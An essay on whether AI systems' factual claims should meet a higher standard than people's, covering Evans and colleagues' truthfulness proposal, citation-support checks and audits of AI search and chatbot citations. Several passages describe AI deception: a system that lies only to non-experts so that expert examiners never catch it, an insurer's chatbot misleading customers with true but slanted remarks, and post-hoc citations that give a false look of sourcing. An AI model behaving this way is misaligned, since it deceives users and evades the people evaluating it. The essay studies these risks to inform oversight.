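Suppose 1,000 people want to know whether they can take a painkiller with a blood-pressure pill. If each asks a different adviser, and each adviser independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, 50 people will get the wrong answer on average, and the number will nearly always be between 30 and 70. If they all ask one model, which has a 5% chance of getting this question wrong and gives everyone the same answer, the average is still 50, but there is a 95% chance that nobody gets the wrong answer and a 5% chance that everyone does.

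The difference appears when people check an answer with others. If an adviser gives someone a wrong answer, a second adviser will contradict it 95% of the time. If she asks two more advisers, the chance that at least one will contradict it is 99.75% (1 − 0.05²). But if she got the wrong answer from the model and checks with two friends who also asked the model, both will confirm it.

If she follows the majority of three advisers, her chance of being wrong falls from 5% to 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. If all three simply asked the model, her chance of being wrong stays at 5%. So a model that replaces the habit of asking three people has to be wrong about one-seventh as often as each of them to leave her no worse off. This is a reason to demand more accuracy from a machine, whether or not machines can assert things or feel shame.

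Real cases are less extreme, partly because human advisers also share mistakes, since they read the same textbooks and repeat the same misconceptions. If c is the chance that two sources got their answer from the same place, then when the first is wrong, the second is also wrong with probability c + (1 − c) × 0.05. If c is one half, that is about 53%. For two copies of a model that always answer alike, c is 1. It is presumably lower for models from different companies, though they learn from much of the same text. A model's answer may also change with the wording of the question, so rewording it can sometimes expose a mistake. If 1,000 people each ask an unrelated question, the model will mislead about 50 of them, as the advisers would.

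A shared mistake is dangerous, but it is also easier to find and fix. An examiner who checks the model's answer about the painkiller has checked it for everyone, whereas finding the 50 mistaken advisers means testing all 1,000. Scale is therefore a better argument for testing a model on common questions before release than for requiring it to give more evidence with every answer.

Deliberate deception is harder to catch this way. Evans and colleagues note that a system that adapts to its audience could tell experts the truth and lie only to people who know little about the subject. The people best able to spot the lies would never hear them, and an examiner who sounded like an expert might not either.

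### Certifiers and adjudicators

Evans and colleagues suggest enforcing the standard through certifiers, who would test a system before release, and adjudicators, who would rule on statements challenged afterwards. These could be government agencies, industry bodies or something decentralized like Wikipedia, and the scheme could be compulsory or optional.

A certifier needs thorough access to the system and some assurance that the company will deploy the same one it submitted. The certifier's test questions may also differ from what customers ask. An adjudicator can look at real conversations, but somebody has to keep records of them, and people mostly report statements they already doubt. This makes shared mistakes a problem, because a customer whose friends all heard the same thing has little reason to complain.

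The bodies would also need a way to add up falsehoods of different sizes. Evans and colleagues mention the option of scoring each claim as (1 − accuracy)^a, where a larger a gives more weight to the worst falsehoods. If a is 1, four claims with an accuracy of 0.75 count as much as one outright falsehood. If a is 4, the four claims add up to about 0.016, compared with 1 for the outright falsehood. The larger value seems closer to how people judge a clerk, since they don't call her a liar for being slightly off several times a day.

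### Conceded costs, criticisms and replies

Some falsehoods are useful, and not all of them can be disclosed. A chatbot can introduce a story as fiction, but a warning would ruin a white lie or an undercover police operation. Evans and colleagues would allow a few supervised exceptions and otherwise let the system decline to comment. To protect a secret, the system has to decline consistently, because an assistant that refuses to discuss its owner's health only when the owner is ill reveals the illness. Evans and colleagues also concede that people who trust AI more will lose more when it is wrong, that compliance will make some uses too expensive to offer, and that a badly designed rule could burden careful companies while others evade it.

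Of the proposal's drawbacks, Evans and colleagues worry most about political capture. A government might appoint sympathetic evaluators, whose rulings could then become precedents or training data for later evaluators, so a biased judgement could last for decades. As a safeguard, they would let a system express almost any opinion with suitable caveats. It could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They would also keep rulings open to revision and perhaps set up several evaluating bodies, though they admit that with more bodies, someone is more likely to capture at least one.

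Critics think this is too optimistic, because influential institutions usually get captured. They also point out that evaluators can only enforce what they themselves believe. In the sixteenth century, a machine certified as truthful would have recommended leeches for a fever. Caveats don't entirely solve this, because people disagree about which claims are controversial enough to need one. Defenders of the proposal reply that capture comes in degrees, that most questions people ask aren't political, and that the proposal should be compared with the alternatives. This reply seems right for questions about drug interactions and insurance terms, but it is much less reassuring for questions whose answers could force a minister to resign.

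Another criticism is that people can be misled without hearing a falsehood. The insurer's chatbot could truthfully tell the customer that many others in her position choose a cheaper treatment. If its training still rewards it for saving the insurer money, a ban on explicit falsehoods may just push it towards such remarks, while a certificate would make customers more trusting. Customers can also be misled when an otherwise well-informed chatbot says "I don't know whether that's covered", which they may reasonably take as a no.

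Evans and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism and proposed a method called truthfulness amplification. The customer asks a follow-up question, such as whether she would change her mind if she researched the subject for a day, or whether an independent auditor would say the chatbot had misled her. A chatbot that has misled her must then admit it, refuse to answer, or state a falsehood that an adjudicator can judge. But the customer has to think of asking, and a chatbot with enough information about her may be able to predict when she won't. The method is probably more useful for certifiers, who could ask a system thousands of such questions before any customer uses it.

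### Explanations from algorithms and from people

Philosophers have had a similar argument about explanations. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argued that some proposed rules hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, because human decisions are opaque too. A loan officer can give reasons for turning someone down but can't describe what her neurons were doing, and her stated reasons may not be what moved her. Zerilli and colleagues thought algorithms should explain their decisions as people do, by giving reasons, and shouldn't normally have to expose their inner workings.

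Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that some situations justify a double standard, and applied this argument to automated transport. A self-driving car might be such a case. If a driver runs a stop sign and says the sun was in her eyes, other people know from experience roughly when that happens. Saying that a car mistook the sign for a speed-limit sign is the same kind of explanation, but it doesn't show whether 100,000 other cars with the same software will do so tomorrow. Engineers have to examine the software to find out. The double standard therefore seems fair when a mistake is both unfamiliar and likely to be repeated, and hard to defend for a one-off decision of a familiar kind.

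For factual claims, Zerilli's position suggests that a chatbot should answer "How do you know?" in the way a person would. A model's account of how it reached an answer may be no more faithful than the loan officer's. Evans and colleagues note that such an account can still help people evaluate the claim. A source the reader can open would probably help more.

### The rules developers have written

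Developers now publish honesty rules for their own models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it to train them. Its central line on honesty calls for standards "substantially higher" than those in many standard visions of human ethics. The blogger Mowshowitz quotes and applauds this line in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Anthropic gives the example of saying you love a gift that you dislike, a white lie that many people think is fine but that it doesn't want Claude to tell.

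This is more than most people expect of each other, though arguably no more than they should. *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* recommends the same document to human readers, who need only replace "Claude" with "you". Forbidding white lies sets a stricter standard of honesty but doesn't require more evidence for sincere statements, since someone who tells a white lie already knows it is false. Anthropic has chosen the test of belief that Evans and colleagues thought inadequate on its own. That choice makes more sense for a developer, who is trying to shape the model's character, than for an outside body that has to prove a violation.

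OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's announcement of the revision, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists honesty and transparency as one of five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In a post about an earlier version, OpenAI compared the model to "a high-integrity human assistant". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The standard of a conscientious human professional is higher than that of casual conversation, but roughly what a good clerk already owes a customer.

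Neither company promises that its models meet these standards. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution, and OpenAI has said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). OpenAI does measure how well its models follow the Spec, using a set of tests it built, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) present in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. Evans and colleagues allowed for certification run by industry, but when a developer grades its own model, customers deciding whether to trust the chatbot still have to rely on what the company tells them.

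## How to check whether a cited source supports a machine's claim

When a chatbot cites a page, users can check its claim without relying on the developer's grading. But the page may not exist, or may not say what the chatbot claims. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for what the reader wants to do. A working link shows only that the source exists. Attribution means linking a generated statement to a source that supports it, so it concerns the second question.

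### "According to this source"

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which many later checks use. A statement s passes with a source P if an ordinary hearer would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". In one of the paper's examples, a system's statement is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The paragraph doesn't give his age, but the hearer can work it out from the two dates, so the statement passes.

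Many sentences in a conversation are clear only in context. If the system outputs just "He was 25 years old", the test applies to the full paraphrase a listener would give from context, including who "he" is and which album came out when he was 25. If no clear paraphrase exists, the sentence fails the test.

Human annotators apply the test in two steps. They first read the answer and any earlier conversation, without the source, and say whether they understand everything in the answer. They then see the source and say whether it supports everything in the answer. Rashkin and colleagues hide the source at first because a reader who can see it may use it to make sense of a muddled sentence without noticing. An answer fails the second step if even one detail is slightly wrong or one choice of words is misleading.

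Five trained annotators judged each example. Any two of them agreed on the second step about 90% of the time. With practice, they took a little over a minute to judge an answer in a conversation and more than four minutes to judge a news summary. Two of the researchers also judged 100 examples and tended to be stricter. For instance, they rejected a statement about John Mayer's charity because the source called its founder only "Mayer".

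A lot of human writing fails the AIS test. In one of the datasets, people chatted about various subjects with Wikipedia passages to help them. Only 15.6% of their replies passed, compared with 92.4% for the best language model. In another, journalists at CNN and the Daily Mail wrote bullet points for their own articles. Of those that annotators could understand, 54.1% passed, compared with 99.4% for a program that copies sentences out of the article. These people hadn't done anything wrong, since the chatters were free to talk about themselves, and a sports reporter who wrote that Blackpool were bottom of the table probably assumed that readers knew. But a chatbot that has to pass AIS on every answer is held to a standard that didn't apply to these writers.

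### The check, step by step

Four minutes of a trained person's time per answer is expensive, so researchers have automated the check. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, built a typical version at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. It goes roughly like this:

1. Split the answer. Software finds the citations and cuts the text into sentences, or better, into single claims. "Cups can be made of glass or plastic" contains two claims, and a source may support only one of them. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues for checking medical answers claim by claim and tracing each claim back to its source. The software also has to guess which sentences a citation covers. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which is how models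 often cite, but it may charge a page with sentences that had nothing to do with it.

2. Fetch each cited page. This fails if the link is dead, or if the site has a paywall or blocks automated visitors.

3. Judge whether the page entails the claim, meaning that someone who accepts the page should accept the claim too. Some checks use a small classifier trained on pairs of sentences, and others give a large language model written instructions. The judge that Onweller and colleagues use gives a 1 if the page supports the facts in the claim, and a 0 if the page contradicts them or doesn't mention them, or if the judge is uncertain.

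4. Add up the results.

### Recall and precision for a four-sentence answer

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines the usual scores for how well citations support a machine's statements. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

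Partial support complicates precision. Liu and colleagues count a partly supporting citation only if the statement's citations fully support it together and none of them does so alone. If F is the number of fully supporting citations, P the number of partly supporting ones that meet this condition, and N the number of all citations, then

precision = (F + P) / N

Here is an invented answer about an open-air swimming pool, with four sentences and five citations:

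| Sentence | Cited pages | What the pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| The lido opened in 1934 and closed for repairs in 2019. | A, B | A gives the opening year and B reports the closure. |
| It reopened in May 2023 with heated water. | C | C reports the reopening in May 2023 but doesn't mention heating. |
| Children under eight must swim with an adult. | D, E | D is the pool's list of rules, which includes this one. E is a review of the café. |
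| Dogs have to stay outside. | none | |

A and B together fully support the first sentence, and D fully supports the third. The second sentence has only partial support and the fourth has none, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. For precision, D counts as full support. A and B count as partial support because each supports half of the first sentence and together they cover all of it. C doesn't count because half of its sentence has no support, and E doesn't count either. Precision is therefore (1 + 2)/5, or 60%. Liu and colleagues also combine the two scores in a harmonic mean, which here is about 55%.

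Small changes in method can change these numbers a lot, so two scores with the same name may not be comparable. If the software splits the answer into six single claims, four of them have support, and recall rises to 67%. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, has a "precision" test in which the judge checks only whether a page supports some key points of the statement. C passes that test, so precision rises to 80%.

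The chatbot could also score 100% on both measures by leaving out the second and fourth sentences and the café review. Visitors would then not learn that the water is warm, which may well be true, or that they should leave the dog at home. Anyone who publishes these scores should also report how much the answers left out.

### Results since 2023

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that write answers (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat) and had human annotators judge the results. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. YouChat lowered the first average, with only 11.1% of its sentences fully supported, compared with between 58.7% and 68.7% for the other three. The test was demanding, since it required a citation for every statement about the world, including "The Pope is Catholic",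 which few people would ask a friend or even a scholar to source.

"Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines" also reports that annotators rated engines with more precise citations as less useful, with a correlation of −0.96. However, that correlation is based on only four averages, and the usefulness ratings ranged only from 4.34 to 4.62 out of 5. The paper's explanation is still plausible. Bing Chat, which had the best precision, often copied sentences from its sources, and copied sentences can be accurate but may not answer the question. When someone asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied accurate sentences about biological evolution.

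Onweller and colleagues tested 14 newer models on research questions that require many searches. For the commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were on the right subject. But the pages supported only 39% of the claims from GPT-5 Mini, the worst of these models, and 77% of the claims from Claude Opus 4.5, the best. The companies have all released newer models since. Raising the limit on search tool uses from 2 to 150 lowered the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts from different pages. Agents that have read more also tend to make more detailed claims, which may contribute to the drop, though they didn't test this.

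In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) report a much lower failure rate. They asked questions about 225 facts that had recently changed, such as which club a footballer plays for. With its own web search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cited a page that contradicted its answer in only 2.6% of graded answers. The two results are compatible because Walters and colleagues counted only contradictions, whereas Onweller and colleagues also counted pages that didn't mention the claim. It is also easier to cite sources for a single fact than for a long report. Researchers have run similar checks on chatbots' answers about news and elections.

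These scores all cover the answers the researchers happened to get. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) points out that the usual benchmarks don't measure whether a system cites the same pages when asked the same question again.

### Medical answers and the judges that check them

Early medical checks mostly looked at whether references were real. Aljamaan and Malki (2024), in *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, asked six chatbots for ten references on each of ten medical subjects. They scored each reference on six bibliographic details, such as the title, and on its relevance to the keywords in the question. About a third of the titles were wrong or invented. A reference could get a perfect score without supporting anything the chatbot had said.

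SourceCheckup, which Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) presented in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, is an automated pipeline that checks the statements in a chatbot's medical answer against the sources it cites. Wu and colleagues ran it on five leading models with 1,200 generated questions, producing more than 40,000 statement-source pairs. GPT-4, acting as the judge, agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, the study found that valid links didn't guarantee that the sources fully supported an answer, even when the model could retrieve documents. Full support is hard to achieve in a long answer. If each of ten statements independently has a 95% chance of being supported, the chance that all ten are supported is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

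Agreement of 88% is close to the rate at which Rashkin's annotators agreed with one another, on different material. It is enough to identify a bad system, but not to score a good one accurately. Suppose a judge is right 88% of the time, both when the source supports the claim and when it doesn't, and a chatbot's sources support 950 of its 1,000 claims. The judge wrongly rejects 114 of the supported claims and correctly rejects 44 of the unsupported ones. The chatbot scores 84% instead of 95%, and nearly three quarters of the rejected claims were supported. If the sources supported only half of the chatbot's claims, the two kinds of error would cancel out and the score would be about right. As chatbots improve, judges have to improve too, or the scores will mostly reflect the judges' mistakes.

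News reports in September 2026 about a new way to verify medical citations trace back to a medRxiv preprint by Shin, Lee and colleagues, which Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarizes. Three models with web search wrote 270 review articles on cardiology, and the researchers compared all 8,050 references with PubMed, the main index of medical papers. They found problems in 11.5% of references from GPT-5.5, 29.2% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of the errors were inventions, while in 77% the identifier was real but belonged to a completely different article.

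The new method, Chain-of-Verification, also relies on a language model. In a test set of 270 references that experts had already judged, it caught 60 of the 62 bad ones and wrongly flagged about three of the good ones. This result is impressive, but the task is narrower than the reports suggest. Yesil Science mentions real papers "cited for claims they never actually made", though the errors it goes on to describe are mismatches between a reference and its identifier. A reference can be correct in every detail and still not support the sentence that cites it.

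A check that only confirms a source exists is also easy to game. In *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, Shi compared six systems that write medical papers. Adding software that repairs citations raised the best system's citation score from 40.0 to 90.9. But according to a review on PREreview, a site where scientists comment on preprints, the software checked only that the replacement references existed. Some may have had little to do with the claims. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) uses an automated checker that looks for more faults, including real sources that the answer misrepresents.

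### Sources that support a claim without having produced it

Even if a cited source passes all these checks, the model may not have used it to produce the answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the model also relied on the source to produce the statement. If someone asks for the capital of Germany, a model may produce "Berlin" from its weights and then attach a retrieved page that says so. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and the resulting answer looks the same as one that came from the page.

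To test for unfaithful citations, the researchers took short phrases that the model Command R+ had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted them without context into other documents, and asked the same questions again. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the doctored document 12% of the time if they had picked that document at random, and 57% of the time if the model had rated it as relevant but hadn't cited it before. This suggests that the model often just matches words. It doesn't show that 57% of ordinary citations are unfaithful, because the researchers built these documents to attract a citation.

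Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) use a more direct test in *Cited but Unused*. They change a fact, usually a date, everywhere in the retrieved passages and ask the question again. If the model gives the false date, it must have used the passages, and if it gives the original, it must have used its memory. In six fairly small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory. The share depends on how far they move the date. For one model, it was 4.6% when they moved the date by a few years and 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for the other claims. The largest Qwen model often responded more sensibly, giving the date in the passage and adding that it looked wrong.

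Abbas and colleagues then used entailment classifiers to try to identify which claims the models had made from memory, but the classifiers did no better than chance. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That doesn't fit their experiment very well, because they had removed the true date from every passage. One model made 35 claims from memory. None of the passages it cited for them contained the claimed date, yet the classifier gave these claims higher support scores on average than the rest. A simpler explanation is that the classifiers fail to detect a single changed date when the rest of the passage matches the claim. If so, they would also miss many ordinary errors. A large language model instructed to compare dates might do better.

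Developers could make citations less faithful by aiming for better scores. Some systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards, which makes their citations unfaithful by design. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) found that this method cited sources for more of the answer than citing while writing did, and that human evaluators rated its results as more accurate and trustworthy.

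A model may write a claim from memory and then cite a page that supports it. It isn't obvious that readers should mind, because a reader who opens the page and finds the claim there has her evidence. Human scholars do this too. A historian who has known a date for thirty years looks up a reference for it while finishing the footnotes, and no editor objects. A rule that every claim must be drawn from the source it cites would therefore be stricter than the one for human scholars. But a reader who doesn't open the page may take the link as a sign that the model consulted it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls this "a misleading facade of credibility". It matters most for facts that change, because a model's memory isn't updated after training.

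### What a supported claim can still get wrong

In August 2026 Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, got 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, with a link to an article on PayPal's own website. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The old article supported the claim, so an automatic judge that looked only at the text would probably pass it. A strict annotator might not, because AIS interprets a statement relative to the time it is made. Liu and colleagues say that "verifiability is not factuality", and Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other tests.

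Getting a model to read its sources seems to help more than getting it to list them. Luna opened no page in 53.6% of its searches and relied on the short extracts in the list of results. When Walters and colleagues gave several models the same stored results, answers based only on extracts were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Harder questions may account for some of this gap. But one model, gemma-4-31b, accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the page itself, and none when the researchers gave it the page.

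Several sources may also be copies of one original. Suppose the rule about children at the lido comes from page D, and two tourism websites have copied it word for word. If the chatbot cites both copies as well, five of its seven citations now count as supporting and precision rises from 60% to 71%, though the copies add no new evidence. The checks cover each page separately, so they can't distinguish three independent sources from one source and two copies.

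These checks can't detect omissions either. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared the citations that GPT-5.1 suggested for scientific papers with those the human authors had used. In a sample chosen so that a third of the human citations pointed to contrasting work, only about 10% of the model's did, even with live web search. Even if every citation from the model supported its sentence, a reader would still not learn about most of the disagreement.

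### The standard that these checks can enforce

A higher standard can mean five things, and support checks best fit one of them, the sourcing obligation. They can establish that a system shows a source and that the source supports the system's claim. They can also serve as a test for admission if software runs them before an answer appears and deletes every sentence that fails. The lido's visitors would then not see the sentence about dogs, and the judge's mistakes would remove some well-sourced sentences too. The checks can't ensure that the system had good grounds before it answered. A test for faithful citations would come closer, but Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods and concluded that even the best signal wasn't accurate enough to act on.

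Journals already require human authors to cite supporting sources, so the standards for human and machine claims there differ in whether anyone checks those sources. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, systematic reviews have found errors in about a quarter of the references in medical journal articles, and peer reviewers don't routinely verify them. These errors may be less serious than a wrong identifier, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 11.5% to 29.6% that Shin and colleagues found. Yesil Science wants journals to require automated verification for papers written with AI. The software works the same way whoever compiled the bibliography, so journals could run it on every paper they receive.

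## Audits of the sources that AI search and news answers cite

People who want stricter rules for machines often assume that machines are wrong more often than people. Since early 2025, journalists, broadcasters and academics have checked the answers of popular chatbots and search engines, and the pages those answers cite. The error rates are often alarming. But the auditors rarely ask people the same questions, so figures for human error have to come from other research.

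### Tracing a quotation to its article

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a news excerpt. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar describe the test in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied an excerpt from each article, keeping only excerpts for which Google listed the original among its first three results. They asked every tool for the headline, publisher, date and link, for a total of 1,600 queries. They counted an answer as fully correct only if the article, publisher and link were all right.

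Together, the tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for xAI's Grok 3. Bad links explain part of Grok 3's result. It often named the right article but gave a made-up URL, and in 154 of its 200 answers the link led to an error page.

ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot declined more often than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free versions, but also more wrong ones because they declined less often.

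A person using a search engine would have done much better than any of these tools. Without one, they would have done much worse but would mostly have admitted not knowing. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar concede that few people use chatbots this way, and they ran each query only once. OpenAI and Microsoft sent general statements that didn't address the findings. All eight tools are now nearly two years old.

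### News answers in 14 languages

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much broader test with the BBC, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and editorializing. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues.

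Of the AI answers, 45% had a significant issue and 81% had at least a minor one. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, while 20% had significant accuracy issues. In late May, for example, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, though he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer.

Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, three times ChatGPT's rate. But all four assistants had significant accuracy issues at similar rates, between 18% and 22% of answers. A reader who judged accuracy by sourcing would therefore have wrongly concluded that Gemini was much less accurate than the others.

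The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% (of 362 answers) to 37% (of 237), which is more than chance would easily produce. Significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could well be chance. The BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, so the real improvement may have been larger.

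The broadcasters have a stake in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. The EBU still relied on the 2025 figures when it called for enforceable accountability in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

### Elections

A citation can be real and support the claim but still come from a political campaign group. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked seven chatbots about elections and published the results in September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one site that looks like a local newspaper but has partisan backing. Only one answer identified the site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, such a site was the only source the text named. One of the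 sites, The Alaska Navigator, belongs to One Nation, a Republican-aligned group.

In NewsGuard's audit, ChatGPT cited a partisan site in 70.8% of its answers and Grok in 29.2%. The audit covered only 24 answers from each chatbot, so the smaller differences among the other chatbots could easily be due to chance. NewsGuard also built its prompts around twelve partisan sites, so an ordinary voter would probably see those sites cited less often. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a browser extension that labels news sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

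NewsGuard measured disclosure, not whether the answers were true. The standard of disclosure for humans depends on who is talking. A neighbour who passes on something from The Alaska Navigator won't mention its owner and probably doesn't know who it is, but an editor would expect a political reporter to find out.

Answers about how and where to vote are easier to mark right or wrong. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, including one in three of Claude's, one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been off, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results through the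 website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. The natural human comparison would be the staff who answer the phone at county election offices.

### Three audits of Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are generated summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results. Three groups audited them in 2026, and two scored the accuracy of the summaries separately from whether the cited sources supported them.

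The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to test Google's AI overviews with 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of factual questions with known answers. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article, reports that 85% of the overviews were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to its Gemini 3 model. But the share of correct overviews whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

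By these figures, the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% (0.85 × 0.63) to about 40% (0.91 × 0.44). Oumi's own figure for February is 39%.

Oumi's test of support was much harder to pass than its test of accuracy. An overview was correct if it answered the question, but fully supported only if its sources backed every claim, including extra details. Oumi checked claims only against the passages that Google's links pointed to, so evidence elsewhere on the page didn't count. Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble real searches. Oumi answered that Gemini models score within about 3% of their SimpleQA results on a corrected version that Google made.

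Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used real searches instead. They ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026, about half of them on sport, and got 7,583 overviews. A language model split these into 98,020 claims, compared each with the full text of the cited pages, and found 11.0% unsupported. The pages didn't mention 7.0%, and contradicted or disagreed about the other 4.1%. Xu and colleagues didn't check whether the claims were true.

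Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test for which doctors specified what a good answer to each question should and shouldn't contain. A classifier rated 47.1% of the statements it could check as supported by the cited pages. It was stricter than human coders, and after correcting for that, Agnoli and colleagues estimated the figure at 56.7%, with an error range of 45% to 69%. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. Google's AI overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

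| | Questions | Claims checked against | Claims without support | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi, February | Short factual questions | Linked passages | 33% | 91% of overviews correct |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Full pages | 11% | Not scored |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | Cited pages | 43%, corrected | 54% of doctors' accuracy points |

The health audit's accuracy score looks worse than it is, because 89% of the lost points were for omissions. For 2,065 of the questions, doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid. More worryingly, 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained such a claim.

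Agnoli and colleagues also found almost no relationship between how well an overview's sources supported it and how accurate and complete it was (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews with no citations scored as well as those with them. This evidence against citations is limited because a support check can't detect omissions, which accounted for most of the lost points, and errors in the two automated scores push any correlation towards zero. Short questions showed a slight positive correlation (0.06). Still, readers have little evidence that a well-sourced overview is more accurate.

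### References that don't exist

Academic references are easier to audit because an auditor can check whether each paper exists. *Study* (Mallett, 2025), an article on Tech.co, describes a Deakin University experiment in which ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, wrote six literature reviews on mental health. Of its 176 references, 35 were invented, 64 were real but had errors such as a wrong date or page number, and 77 were correct. Nearly all the invented references included a digital identifier, and 64% of those identifiers led to a real paper on an unrelated subject.

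Newer models with web search rarely invent papers, a large improvement over earlier models. In the cardiology test by Shin and colleagues, fewer than two in every thousand references were invented, but wrong identifiers were still common.

### How often people get it wrong

Hannah Jergas and Christopher Baethge have twice pooled studies that checked whether the works cited in medical papers supported the sentences citing them. This is close to what citation precision measures for machines. In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), they found that 25.4% of quotations were wrong and 11.9% were seriously wrong. Their later review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (2025), covers 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations, and puts the rates at 16.9% and 8.0%. They found no significant improvement over the years, so the drop between the reviews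 is probably due more to which studies they included than to authors becoming more careful.

These specialists are writing about their own subject, usually with months to do it and peer reviewers to catch mistakes, yet about one in twelve of their citations seriously misrepresents the cited work.

Newspapers don't appear to be much more accurate. For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), Scott Maier surveyed 4,800 people about stories in which 14 American newspapers had used them as sources. They found errors in 61% of local news and feature stories. Some may have been overly sensitive about emphasis, but people generally know basic facts about themselves, such as their job titles and whether they attended a meeting.

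### Why the rates don't line up

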